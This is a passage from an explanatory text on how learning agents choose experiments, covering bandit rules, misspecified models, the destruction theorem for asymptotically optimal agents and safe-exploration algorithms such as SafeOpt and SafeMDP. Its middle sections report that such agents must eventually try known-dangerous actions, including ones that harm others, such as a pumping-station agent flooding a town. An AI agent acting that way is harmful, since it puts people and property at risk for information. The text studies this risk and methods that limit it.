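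The greedy method beat Deep Adaptive Design in another of Hedman and colleagues' tests, in which simulated people compared baskets of goods ten times. It gained 13.3 nats of information, against 10.2 for Deep Adaptive Design. Many answers fell at the ends of the response scale, which made Deep Adaptive Design's policy hard to train, and training often settled on a poor one. Step-DAD gained 13.9 nats, but the standard errors were too large to show whether it was better than the greedy method.

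Training can also produce a policy that chooses the same experiment again and again. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in policies trained to find which of many factors affect a result. Each factor can be set high or low, so twelve factors allow 4,096 combinations. Repeating one combination can average out noise, but it can't separate the effects of factors whose settings never change. The researchers added a training penalty that kept the choices varied. In simulations, their method matched or beat the best non-adaptive method, with the largest gains when there were few experiments relative to the number of factors.

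### Greedy choice and planning ahead

The most informative first experiment can be the wrong one even when the agent cares only about information. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a valve is open and thinks the probability is 1/2. A sensor always detects the valve's position, but there is an independent 50% chance that it is wired backwards and reports the opposite. The agent can read the sensor, inspect its wiring, or listen to the pipe, which gives the right answer 90% of the time. It has time for two experiments.

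Reading the sensor or inspecting the wiring alone yields no information about the valve. Listening yields 0.53 bits, so a greedy agent listens first. The sensor and the wiring still yield nothing individually, so it listens again. If the listening errors are independent, it gains a total of 0.74 bits on average. An agent that plans ahead reads the sensor and inspects the wiring, which together settle the question and yield the full bit.

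A greedy agent could get this right if it also counted information about the wiring. But if it counted information about everything, it would have just as much reason to look up any irrelevant fact that would give it a full bit of information.

An early experiment can also prepare the system for later ones. Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu simulated a reactor in which too much food might slow the growth of microbes. Their policy began with a pulse of food, whether or not this inhibition was present. The pulse brought the food concentration into the range where inhibition would be visible, and the policy then timed later feeding according to the response.

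Greedy choice works better when experiments substitute for one another, so that each one reduces the value of the next. Suppose an agent is estimating the success rate of a treatment and initially considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n successes and n failures, one more trial has an expected information gain, in nats, of

ln 2 − [1/(n + 2) + 1/(n + 3) + … + 1/(2n + 2)].

The first trial yields 0.193 nats of information. After one success and one failure, the next trial yields 0.110, and after five of each, 0.040. From then on, the gain is roughly inversely proportional to the number of trials. If every trial uses the same resources, further trials eventually stop being worth running.

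*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) uses this property to justify choosing measurements of an unknown function greedily. Finding the most informative set of points is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But because the returns diminish, picking the most informative remaining point each time gives at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible information gain. This guarantee does not cover the valve example, because inspecting the wiring raises the value of the sensor reading from zero to one bit.

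In principle, an agent can always find the best sequence of experiments by planning over its own future beliefs, which is called Bayes-adaptive planning. For example, if an agent can press two buttons that pay out at unknown rates, its beliefs depend only on its prior and on how many payouts and blanks each button has given. The agent works backwards from the final press. For every possible record of payouts and blanks, it calculates the value of each action, taking into account how the result would change its beliefs and later choices. Rainforth and colleagues note that adaptive experimental design has the same structure, with information gain as the reward.

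The difficulty is that the number of possible records grows rapidly with the number of buttons. After 100 presses, two buttons have 176,851 possible records, which a computer can handle easily, but ten buttons have about 5 × 10²¹. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020) notes that looking only one step ahead avoids this growth but doesn't guarantee the best policy. The best policy is easier to find in some special cases. In the 1970s, John Gittins showed that the agent can calculate a separate index for each option and choose the highest, provided that the options are independent, only the chosen one changes, and later rewards count for less at a constant rate.

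### When experiments also earn rewards

In a bandit problem, each press of a button is both an experiment and a chance to earn something. Suppose a familiar button has paid out on 6 of 10 presses and a new one on 1 of 2. If the agent started with a uniform prior for each payout rate, it now expects the familiar button to pay 58% of the time and the new one 50%. As before, whether it should try the new one depends on how many presses it has left. The agent can use one of several rules to make this choice without working through every possible future.

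An agent using upper confidence bounds gives each button the benefit of the doubt. In a common version of the rule, the score is

observed average + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number for that button. The agent presses the button with the highest score. The second term is larger for buttons it has tried less often, so the new button scores 2.08 and the familiar one 1.30.

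Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, uses chance instead. The agent draws a possible payout rate for each button from its current beliefs, then presses the button with the higher draw. It therefore chooses each button with the probability it gives to that button being the better one. For the new button this is 5/13, or 38%. The table shows what happens if the new button gives a blank on every further press.

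| New button's record | Confidence score, new | Confidence score, familiar | Thompson sampling: chance of pressing new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 2.08 | 1.30 | 38% |
| 1 of 3 | 1.64 | 1.32 | 23% |
| 1 of 4 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 14% |
| 1 of 5 | 1.24 | 1.34 | 9% |

With confidence bounds, the agent presses the new button three more times before returning to the familiar one. With Thompson sampling, it will probably press the familiar button straight away, but it always has some chance of trying the new one again. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* shows that, with confidence bounds, the average regret per press falls towards zero if the maximum information gain from T presses grows slowly enough with T.

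Neither rule calculates how much a press would reveal about which button is better, so an agent using Thompson sampling would never press a button that it knew gave no reward, even if that button displayed the name of the best one.

Information-directed sampling, a rule due to Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy, takes this information into account. The agent chooses the probabilities of its actions to minimize

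(expected regret)² / expected information gain about which action is best.

Here, regret is the difference between the payout rate of the better button and that of the button pressed. Pressing the familiar button has an expected regret of 0.071 and an expected information gain of 0.006 nats. For the new button, the figures are 0.154 and 0.051 nats, which is about twice the regret and nine times the information. The ratio of squared expected regret to expected information gain is lowest when the agent presses the new button with a probability of about 60%.

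Active inference, a theory that Karl Friston and colleagues developed in neuroscience, combines reward and information in a sum. The agent represents its preferences as probabilities, giving higher probabilities to outcomes it prefers. In a simple one-step version, it minimizes the expected free energy,

−(expected log preference) − (expected information gain).

Suppose the agent gives a payout a preference of 0.8 and a blank 0.2. The familiar button then scores 0.116 higher on the preference term and the new one scores 0.070 higher on information about the payout rates, so the agent presses the familiar button. If its preference for a payout were only 0.6, the familiar button's advantage on the preference term would shrink to 0.034 and the agent would press the new one. The choice changes at a preference of about 0.70.

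The strength of the agent's preferences therefore determines how much reward it will give up for information. But the actual value of information also depends on how many decisions remain. With a preference of 0.6 and one press left, the agent would still choose the new button, although it could never use what it learned.

### When the model is wrong

All these methods rely on the agent's model to predict what experiments will reveal. If no hypothesis in the model is true, choosing the experiments it predicts will be most informative can be worse than choosing at random.

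Suppose a quantity y equals x² plus some noise, for x between 0 and 1, but the agent assumes the relationship is a straight line. The agent can learn most about a line's slope and height by measuring at the two ends of the range, so it takes all its measurements at x = 0 and x = 1. After enough of them, it settles on the line y = x. This line fits the average result at both ends, so further measurements there only make the agent more confident. But at x = 0.5 the line predicts 0.5, while the true average is 0.25. Measurements spread evenly over the range would lead to the line y = x − 1/6, whose mean squared error over that range is a sixth as large.

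Rainforth and colleagues give linear regression as an extreme example of this failure, since the most informative points lie at the ends of the range whatever the prior. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) point out that, when the amount of noise is fixed in advance, the results don't affect which points the agent chooses, because its remaining uncertainty about the line depends on where it has measured and not on what it found. No result at the ends would therefore lead the agent to measure in the middle.

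Sloman and colleagues compared choosing experiments adaptively with choosing them at random, in simulations where the true curve was quadratic. When the agent's model allowed for such a curve, the agent learned faster with adaptive choice but reached the same accuracy with either method. When the model allowed only straight lines, adaptive choice led to worse predictions than random choice, especially when the model was far from the truth. Results were similar in a simulation of people choosing between gambles, where the agent assumed the wrong theory of how they chose.

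In the straight-line simulations, adaptive choice was no longer at a disadvantage when the agent assumed ten times as much noise. Almost all of the benefit came from the agent making less confident predictions, since the benefit remained when the researchers kept the original measurement points. But an agent that assumes more noise learns less from each result, even when its model was already right.

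Designers use the model both to simulate a policy's training data and to score its designs. Hedman and colleagues trained a policy to locate the source of a signal, then changed the distribution of true locations. As the change grew, the information gained by Deep Adaptive Design fell to almost nothing, while Step-DAD still gained some because it could retrain on real results. Even with a correct model, early results can mislead a policy. In 10 of 5,000 simulated reactor runs, unusual early measurements led Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu's policy to stop feeding the microbes, and the food ran out. The resulting estimates were poor, though the researchers found that longer training taught the policy to avoid this.

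*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* instead allows for a wrong model when choosing the design. It treats the choice as a game in which an adversary can change the process that generates the data, as long as the process stays within a set distance of the agent's model. The agent chooses the design with the best worst-case information gain. It also updates its beliefs more cautiously, using

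posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^α,

where α is between 0 and 1. In the safe-procedure example, an ordinary update after one pass raises the probability of safety from 0.80 to 0.97. With α = 0.5, it rises only to 0.92.

The paper tested this on a simulated comparison of two options, where the success counts varied more than the model predicted. The standard method estimated the success rates with a typical error of 0.106. With α = 0.115, the robust method reduced this to 0.071. Part of the improvement came from more cautious updating, which also reduced the error for randomly chosen designs, from 0.109 to 0.090. In a linear regression with more extreme results than the model predicted, the error fell only from 0.257 to 0.247. In both tests the model was wrong only about the variation around the averages, unlike the agent that mistook a curve for a straight line.

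Robust designs can also be too cautious. With 100 subjects to divide between the two options, the standard method assigned 41 to the first, while the robust method with α = 0.147 assigned none. The robust method's average error was lower, but its experiment could reveal nothing about the first option, so it would be a poor way to find out which option was better. The agent also has to choose α before seeing the data, and as α approaches zero, every experiment appears worthless.

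A simpler precaution is to reserve some experiments for checking the model. Sloman and colleagues suggest adding exploratory trials. Lovell, Zauner and Gunn (2011), in *Exploration and Exploitation in an Artificial Experimenter*, used surprising results to decide when to switch between testing existing hypotheses and looking for behaviour those hypotheses did not capture. Surprise alone would not have helped the straight-line agent, because its measurements at the two ends kept matching its predictions. It needed some measurements in the middle, even though its model predicted they would be less informative.

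## Why thorough exploration fails where mistakes cannot be undone

The agent that fitted a straight line to a curve went wrong because the truth was not among its hypotheses. One remedy is to give some prior probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, does this and gives simpler environments more. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with 1/1,024 of the other's probability. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for this prior. No computer could run it exactly, but theorists use it to study what an ideal learner could achieve.

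Some of the environments AIXI considers contain traps. Whichever of the two irreversible actions in the earlier example the agent takes, there is a possible environment in which the other would have earned far more reward on every later step. No agent can therefore guarantee low regret in every environment. Theorists have asked for something weaker, that the agent eventually acts as well as possible from the situation it has reached. Even this requires a dangerous amount of exploration.

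### Optimal in the end

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a strong and a weak form of this demand. Both use the value of a policy, which is a weighted average of the rewards it can expect from now on. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the value is

V = (1 − γ) × (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where r₀ is the next expected reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. Since every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does V. Let V* be the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, V* − V tends to 0 with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of V* − V over all the steps so far tends to 0. A weakly optimal agent may go on making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

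Neither definition penalizes an agent for entering a trap. If every future reward will be 0 whatever the agent does, V and V* are both 0, so the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter pointed this out themselves and thought it unavoidable for learning in non-ergodic environments.

Suppose an old button gives a reward of 1/2 on every press. A new button gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 on every press from then on, but that step may never come. However many times the new button has given 0, it might start giving 1 on the next step. If the agent gives up on it for good, then in some environment the agent will get 1/2 per step forever when it could have got 1. So as long as an asymptotically optimal agent exists, it has to keep trying the new button, though it can do so less and less often.

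Lattimore and Hutter used a harder version of this problem, in which the better reward appears only after a long unbroken run of presses on the worse button. They proved that an agent that never acts at random can't be strongly optimal in all computable environments if its discounting is computable. The agent loses a fixed share of its value on each run, so if the better reward doesn't exist, a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making these runs. But then it would also miss a better reward that became available only after it stopped. An agent can avoid this by exploring at random. If it explores at step t with probability 1/t, it explores less and less often but never stops, because these probabilities add up without limit.

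### Three agents that keep exploring

Researchers have found several agents that meet some form of the demand. Two of them explore by imitating a knowledge-seeking agent. Orseau proposed this kind of agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*. Its goal is to explore its world completely, and it gets no external reward. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes several versions, including two that get utility from observations they considered improbable. This works where nothing is random, but such an agent could toss a fair coin forever and keep getting utility from the results. A later version avoids this by getting its utility from information gain.

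Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) showed in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that this later version learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take, and that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. An agent that seeks information has a reason to avoid a trap with nothing to observe, because it could learn nothing more there.

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore and Hutter designed, normally maximizes expected reward. When the information it expects to gain from exploring exceeds a threshold that falls over time, it behaves like a knowledge-seeking agent for a stretch of steps. According to Cohen and colleagues, this makes BayesExp weakly optimal if its prior has finite entropy. There is then only a finite amount of information to gain, so the exploratory stretches become rarer, and between them the agent has nearly accurate beliefs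 about what every course of action would bring.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, achieved the strong form with an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, each planned to yield as much information as possible. At each step, the probability that it takes the next action of a particular m-step expedition is

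min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain},

where η is a constant. This caps the probability at 1/2 for a one-step expedition and 1/12 for each step of a two-step one. Inq doesn't commit itself to finishing, so it draws both steps of a two-step expedition in succession with a probability of at most 1/144. If it always saw long expeditions through, its value would drop sharply every time it set out on one. As the information runs out, the total probability of exploring tends to 0 and Inq's choices approach the best available. The proof requires that Inq does not become more and more far-sighted as it ages.

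Neither Inq nor BayesExp shares the knowledge-seeker's caution about traps. When Inq plans an expedition of m steps, it counts only the information it will gain in those m steps, so a trap on the last step does not reduce that total. Leike and Hutter (2015) observe in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

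Thompson sampling, which earlier chose between buttons by drawing a payout rate for each, also works in general environments. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) have the agent draw a complete environment from its posterior and follow the best policy for that environment. The agent follows it long enough to cover most of the future it cares about, then draws again. They prove that the expected value of V* − V tends to 0, but also show that the agent is not strongly optimal. In their counterexample, the agent keeps checking a path that might have opened, and each time it carries on for a second step when turning back would be better. They left open whether the agent is weakly optimal, although Cohen and colleagues say it is.

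### The destruction theorem

Leike and colleagues warned that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because any of them might hide treasure. Cohen and colleagues formalized this warning as a theorem, which Cohen called "nothing too surprising" in a forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven: the agent's value never gets arbitrarily close to 1. This rules out near-maximal rewards that go on forever. An agent receiving those could safely stop exploring, since nothing it had left untried could be much better. The agent could still receive the maximum reward infinitely often. For example, if it got 1 on every second step and 0 in between, its value with γ = 0.9 would never exceed 0.53.

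The main step in the proof is the "Try Everything" lemma, which applies to any recognizable situation that keeps recurring. For every policy a computer could carry out and every number of steps m, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow that policy for m steps from that situation infinitely often.

Suppose, for contradiction, that a strongly optimal agent keeps passing a red switch but only ever pulls it three times. Now imagine a second environment, identical to the real one except that a fourth pull brings a reward of 1 on every step from then on. The agent never makes a fourth pull, so its observations are equally probable in both environments, and it behaves the same way in both. But in the second environment, pulling the switch would have a value of 1 every time the agent passed it. By the No Heaven assumption, the value the agent actually gets stays below 1 by some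 margin. Its shortfall in the second environment therefore does not tend to 0, so the agent is not strongly optimal. The same argument rules out every other finite number of pulls. The proof extends this to policies that take several steps by adding one step at a time.

Even with no evidence for the jackpot on the fourth pull, the agent can't dismiss the possibility as far-fetched. It is required to eventually act optimally in every computable environment, and the one with the jackpot is computable.

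Now suppose that destruction stays within reach, meaning that some situation keeps recurring from which some policy would destroy the agent within k steps with probability at least ε. The lemma implies that the agent follows that policy infinitely often. Its chance of surviving N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N, which tends to 0 as N grows. If ε is 1%, this bound is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.7% after 500. So, with probability 1, either the agent is eventually destroyed or destruction stops being within reach. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because destruction may remain within reach on occasions too rare to make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

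Getting better at avoiding accidents does not help the agent, because the lemma also covers the policies most likely to destroy it. The proof also works if destruction is replaced by any other event, including harm to somebody else. A strongly optimal agent in a pumping station will eventually flood the town if it always has some way to do so.

### What "incapacitated" means

Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated when it can no longer destroy itself. They compare this to a psychiatric hospital keeping pens from patients, who could use them to destroy themselves. Anyone free to drive a car or climb a ladder could seriously harm themselves, so a person with no way to do so would have lost many other abilities too. They grant that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the ability to destroy itself and plays no worse without it.

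The formal condition also covers milder cases. Suppose the most reliable way for an agent to destroy itself works with probability 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on, perhaps because engineers keep improving the safeguards. The agent would have an even chance of surviving infinitely many attempts. Because the probability eventually falls below any fixed ε > 0, destruction counts as out of reach, although the agent may still be able to do everything else it could do before. "Destroyed or incapacitated" therefore includes well-protected agents. The paper's bleaker reading is most plausible for an agent that acts widely in the world, because nobody could remove every danger to it without also removing most of what it can do.

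### When a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem does not apply to it. In 2010, Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that it was at least weakly optimal. Lattimore and Hutter explain that Orseau's proof works by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this surprising because Bayesian agents are supposed to balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

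Cohen and colleagues show how this happens in an example based on the two buttons above. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the new button will never give reward. It assigns a probability of 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to the hypothesis that the button starts giving reward at step i, which is 1/4 for step 0 and 1/12 for step 1. Its discount factor γ is 0.9.

At step 0, pressing the old button forever has a value of 0.5. If the agent tries the new button instead, there is a 1/4 chance that it pays, and then the agent can collect 1 forever. Otherwise it gets 0 once and can return to the old button, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value of trying is

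0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

so the agent should explore.

Now suppose it tries the new button at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting time up to 100. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the button will never pay rises to 102/103, leaving only 1/103 for all later starting times together. Even if the button would start paying at once in all of those remaining cases, another try would be worth at most

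102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than the 0.5 from the old button. Pressing the old button reveals nothing about the new one, so these probabilities never change and the agent never tries again. By the same calculation, a failed try at step 9 would already have been enough to make it stop.

If the new button starts giving reward at step 1,000, the agent will get half the reward it could have had from then on. It knew this might happen but thought it too unlikely to justify trying the button again. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

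Stopping exploration early can also lose much less reward where nothing is dangerous. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one option always gives a reward slightly below 1. One of n other options gives 1 and the rest give nothing, but the agent does not know which one gives 1. With 100 other options and a sure reward of 0.99, a Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.9 always takes the sure reward and gives up a total reward of 1 over 100 steps. Thompson sampling tries about 50 options on average to find the best one, and gives up about 50.

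### When the prior is too fearful

The agent with the two buttons had good reason to give up, but Leike and Hutter prove that a Bayes-optimal agent can also give up without one. For any computable policy that earns some reward, however poor the policy is, there is a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow it as long as its expected value stays above a chosen threshold ε. AIXI does this even though the prior gives some probability to every computable environment.

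The construction adds one more hypothesis to an ordinary prior. Under this hypothesis, the world behaves just as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows a given policy, but once the agent departs from it, the reward is 0 forever. The odds of the new hypothesis against the ordinary prior are 1 to ε. If ε is 0.1, the new hypothesis has a probability of about 91%. Departing from the policy then has a value of at most 0.091, because the agent gets 0 if the new hypothesis is true and at most 1 if it is false. A policy with a value of only 0.11 is therefore better than anything else the agent could try.

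Experience never corrects this belief. As long as the agent follows the policy, the new hypothesis and the ordinary prior make the same predictions, so no observation changes the odds between them. AIXI learns to predict what happens under the policy it follows, but it learns nothing about what would happen if it did something else. For example, in a task that rewards correct predictions of the next bit, such a prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, even though random guessing would get half of them right on average.

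Leike and Hutter regard such priors as unnatural, and the theorem does not imply that an ordinary prior would have this effect. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. The construction leaves every environment with at least ε/2 of its original probability, or 5% here, so a designer who checked only that the prior excluded nothing would miss the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that added exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can alleviate it. But an agent that has to test its fears will learn which are well founded by suffering the harm it feared, as well as learning which are unfounded.

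### How far the theorem reaches

The destruction theorem is about infinite time and gives no time by which destruction becomes likely. Suppose an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, and each exploration has a 1% chance of destroying it. After a million steps, it will have explored about 14 times on average and still has an 87% chance of having survived. That chance falls to one half only around step 10³⁰. For an agent that will run for a year and explore this rarely, the theorem gives little reason for alarm.

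In practice, however, agents usually explore most at the beginning, when they know least. Cohen and colleagues simulated Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in a grid of 100 cells, where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. Over 20 runs, these agents explored until they fell into traps, and did worse than Mentee, an agent from the same paper that leaves its exploring to a mentor. These were approximate versions that planned only six steps ahead, and traps were far more common than in most real settings. Even so, the agents fell into traps in far fewer than 10³⁰ steps.

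The theorem also depends on how many environments the agent considers possible. If the agent with the two buttons knew that the new one would start giving rewards by step 100 or never, it could press that button at step 100, and if it got nothing, it could stop trying it and still be strongly optimal. Taken literally, the strong form of the theorem doesn't apply to any program that could be run, because no computable policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments. For any deterministic computable policy, Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action the policy would not take and 0 for every action it would.

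But the proof of the "Try Everything" lemma uses only the real environment and copies of it with a jackpot added, not all computable environments. An agent that must end up optimal in this much smaller class faces the same problem. To avoid it, the agent needs a reason to dismiss the jackpots. If that reason is mistaken, the agent may miss something valuable, as the straight-line agent did when it never measured in the middle.

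A defender of ordinary reinforcement learning could reply that most practical settings are close to ergodic, so agents can repair nearly all their mistakes. Some results support this reply. Leike and Hutter note that in ergodic environments where the next state depends only on the current state and action, a Bayes-optimal agent is strongly optimal if its planning horizon grows without limit. Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling's average regret per step tends to 0 if the agent can recover from its mistakes and its discounting meets mild conditions.

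The recovery condition is stricter than it sounds, because the reward lost while recovering must shrink towards 0 as a share of the future reward the agent cares about. A 100-step repair matters less and less to an agent that looks further ahead as it ages. But for an agent with a constant discount factor γ of 0.9, the rewards after such a repair carry only about 0.003% of the total weight, so the repair is almost as bad as a trap, however late the repair happens.

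Cohen and colleagues also object that it is not enough for an environment to be nearly ergodic. An algorithm designed for noise that follows a bell curve often does only slightly worse when the real noise is a little different, but one designed for an ergodic environment may fail catastrophically in a real environment because it ignores the possibility of irreversible mistakes.

The defence is strongest where somebody has removed the traps, as in a simulator or a fenced test area. Cohen and colleagues compare this to childhood, when parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic. The child may break an arm but not a neck, and by adulthood should have learned enough to recognize which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate. Parents can do this because they already know which falls are dangerous, but the designers of a new kind of agent may not know the equivalent dangers.

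## Keeping experiments within known limits

Designers who don't know every danger an agent will face may still know one setting that is certainly safe, or how quickly danger can grow as the agent moves away from it. Several methods use this knowledge to let an agent experiment alone while ruling out harm or limiting its probability. These agents don't try everything, so the destruction theorem doesn't apply to them, but they may never find the best option.

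### Growing a safe region

Suppose an agent is looking for the best dose of a drug, and every dose has a safety score that must not fall below 0. The score is 1 at dose 0, and the agent assumes that it changes by at most 2 per unit of dose. Under this assumption, the score can't fall below 0 before dose 0.5, so the agent may try any dose up to 0.5. It tries 0.5 and measures a score of 0.8. The score can't fall below 0 within the next 0.4 units of dose, so the agent may now try doses up to 0.9.

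In general, the agent may try a new dose x′ if it has already measured some dose x for which

f(x) − L × |x′ − x| ≥ h,

where f is the safety score, L is the fastest rate at which it can change, and h is the lowest acceptable score. If the score really falls by a steady 0.4 per unit, the next limits are 1.22 and about 1.48. They keep approaching 2.5, where the score reaches 0.

In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) turned this rule into SafeOpt, an algorithm for noisy readings. It fits a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over smooth curves, to the readings so far. It then applies the rule to the lower end of a confidence interval for f(x) instead of to f(x) itself. The agent needs at least one safe dose to start from. It then measures the dose it is most uncertain about among those that might be best or might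 extend the safe region. If the assumptions hold, then with high probability every trial is safe and the agent eventually comes close to the best dose it could have certified.

That dose may be much worse than the best safe one. If the score falls below 0 between doses 1.2 and 1.5, the agent will never try a dose above 1.5, however good. Even a positive score can stop the agent if it is too close to 0. If the agent can learn the score only to within 0.1, a single dose with a score of 0.05 prevents it from certifying any higher dose as safe. No algorithm with the same information could do better, so Sui and colleagues compare SafeOpt only with the best dose within reach. They tested it on film recommendations, where the aim was to avoid films a user would strongly dislike, and on spinal cord stimulation. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied SafeOpt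 to the controllers of small drones.

### When the assumed slope is wrong

Suppose the score can actually change by as much as 5 per unit. The agent should have gone no further than dose 0.2, because the score at 0.5 could have been as low as −1.5, and it was lucky to get a reading of 0.8. Suppose also that the score stays at 0.8 until dose 0.6 and then falls by 5 per unit. It reaches 0 at dose 0.76 and −0.7 at dose 0.9, a dose the agent believes is safe. The agent could not have predicted this drop from its readings of 1 and 0.8, which fit a slope of only 0.4. Smaller steps might have helped, because readings at doses 0.60 and 0.65 would have been 0.80 and 0.55, revealing the steeper slope while the agent was still safe.

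The slope may also be steepest at the edge of the safe region. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose distance from balance is multiplied by a constant at every step. If the constant is 0.9999, the system gradually returns to balance, but if it is 1.0001, the distance keeps growing. Measurements taken well inside the safe region can therefore be a poor guide to what happens at its edge.

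SafeOpt also assumes that the agent knows an upper limit on the curve's norm, a number that is larger for curves that vary more sharply. Without this limit, the confidence intervals are not valid. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers currently lack a reliable way to derive the limit from what they know about a machine. To the researchers' knowledge, all earlier implementations used a rule of thumb instead, usually an interval of two standard deviations on either side of the estimate. The guarantee no longer holds under such a rule, and in the researchers' simulations the true curve sometimes fell outside the interval.

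Fiedler and colleagues therefore base safety only on a limit to the slope and a limit to the measurement error. If readings in the dose example could be wrong by up to 0.1, the agent would treat 0.8 as 0.7 and stop at dose 0.85 instead of 0.9. In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) extended the method to several safety scores at once. They used it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving test car, with one lap for each trial, and report that the car stayed on the track and met every other safety constraint. They note that an earlier project, which tuned a single parameter on a race car, had some violations. The new method guarantees safety if the two limits are correct. The limits may be wrong, but an engineer can at least judge whether a slope is plausible.

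Tokmak and colleagues kept the norm but estimated it from the data. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random curves that fit the readings so far, then picks an estimate larger than most of their norms. In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low for only two. They also compared their algorithm with SafeOpt on a function whose true norm was 5, and theirs found the best setting safely. With an assumed norm of 25, SafeOpt stayed safe but did not find the best setting in the time allowed, and with an assumed norm of 1, it tried unsafe settings.

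The algorithm's guarantee depends on the true curve being like the random ones, which the researchers acknowledge amounts to assuming a prior. Even then, with their settings, the guarantee is only 99% confidence that the whole series of trials has at least an 89% probability of being safe. The algorithm did better than this in their tests, but a designer would want a stronger guarantee for trials that could kill someone.

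### Rehearsing in a simulator

An agent can make its worst mistakes in a simulator before it controls anything real. Tokmak and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning, with no safety limits, to train policies for six simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft on the moon. They then altered the simulations, for instance by adding wind to the landing task, and treated the altered versions as the real world. The policies were still safe but no longer the best available. The new algorithm adjusted their actions and improved the reward in all six tasks without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt with too low a norm often ran unsafe trials, some of which crashed the lander. In a separate experiment, the new algorithm tuned the controller of a real pendulum over 30 trials, all of them safe.

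Training in the simulator gave the agent the safe starting point that these methods need. However, a policy that is safe in simulation is a safe starting point only if the real environment is similar enough. If it isn't, the first real trial may cause an accident. Here the researchers chose how the two environments differed, and the "real world" for the six tasks was another simulation, so the results provide little evidence about larger differences.

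Simulators can also give the agent a false limit. Menn and colleagues suggest using simulation data to estimate how fast a safety score can change. If the simulated score never changed by more than 2 per unit, while the real one could change by 5, the agent would make the same mistake as in the dose example. Real measurements inside the safe region might correct the estimate, but only if the difference was visible there.

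### Being able to get back

An agent choosing doses can go straight from any dose to any other, but a robot has to travel between places, and a place that is safe to stand may have no safe way out. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adapts SafeOpt to this problem. A Markov decision process is an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The paper's algorithm, SafeMDP, enters a state only if it can certify that the state is safe, reach it safely, and return safely to the region it had already certified. A rover using it would not drop onto a solid ledge that it could not climb back from. The paper proves that SafeMDP eventually explores everything it can certify this way, with a high probability of staying safe throughout. But the algorithm must be told in advance where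 each action leads, so it handles uncertainty only about which states are safe.

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) had already considered agents that are unsure where their actions lead. Their agent assumes that somebody will recall it at an unknown moment. It accepts a plan only if the probability of getting home, averaged over its beliefs and over where it might be when recalled, is at least δ, a threshold the designer chooses. An agent in an ergodic environment would always pass this test.

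The agent must have one plan for returning that works well enough across its hypotheses. Suppose a rover can enter a valley with only one way out, which is equally likely to be at the north or the south end. If the rover has no time to try both, it has only a 50% chance of getting home, even though it knows that a way out exists.

Averaging the hypotheses into a single model doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a gate on the way home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. The average model predicts that the gate will open on half of all attempts, so an agent using it would expect to get through eventually. But if the first attempt fails, all the others will too.

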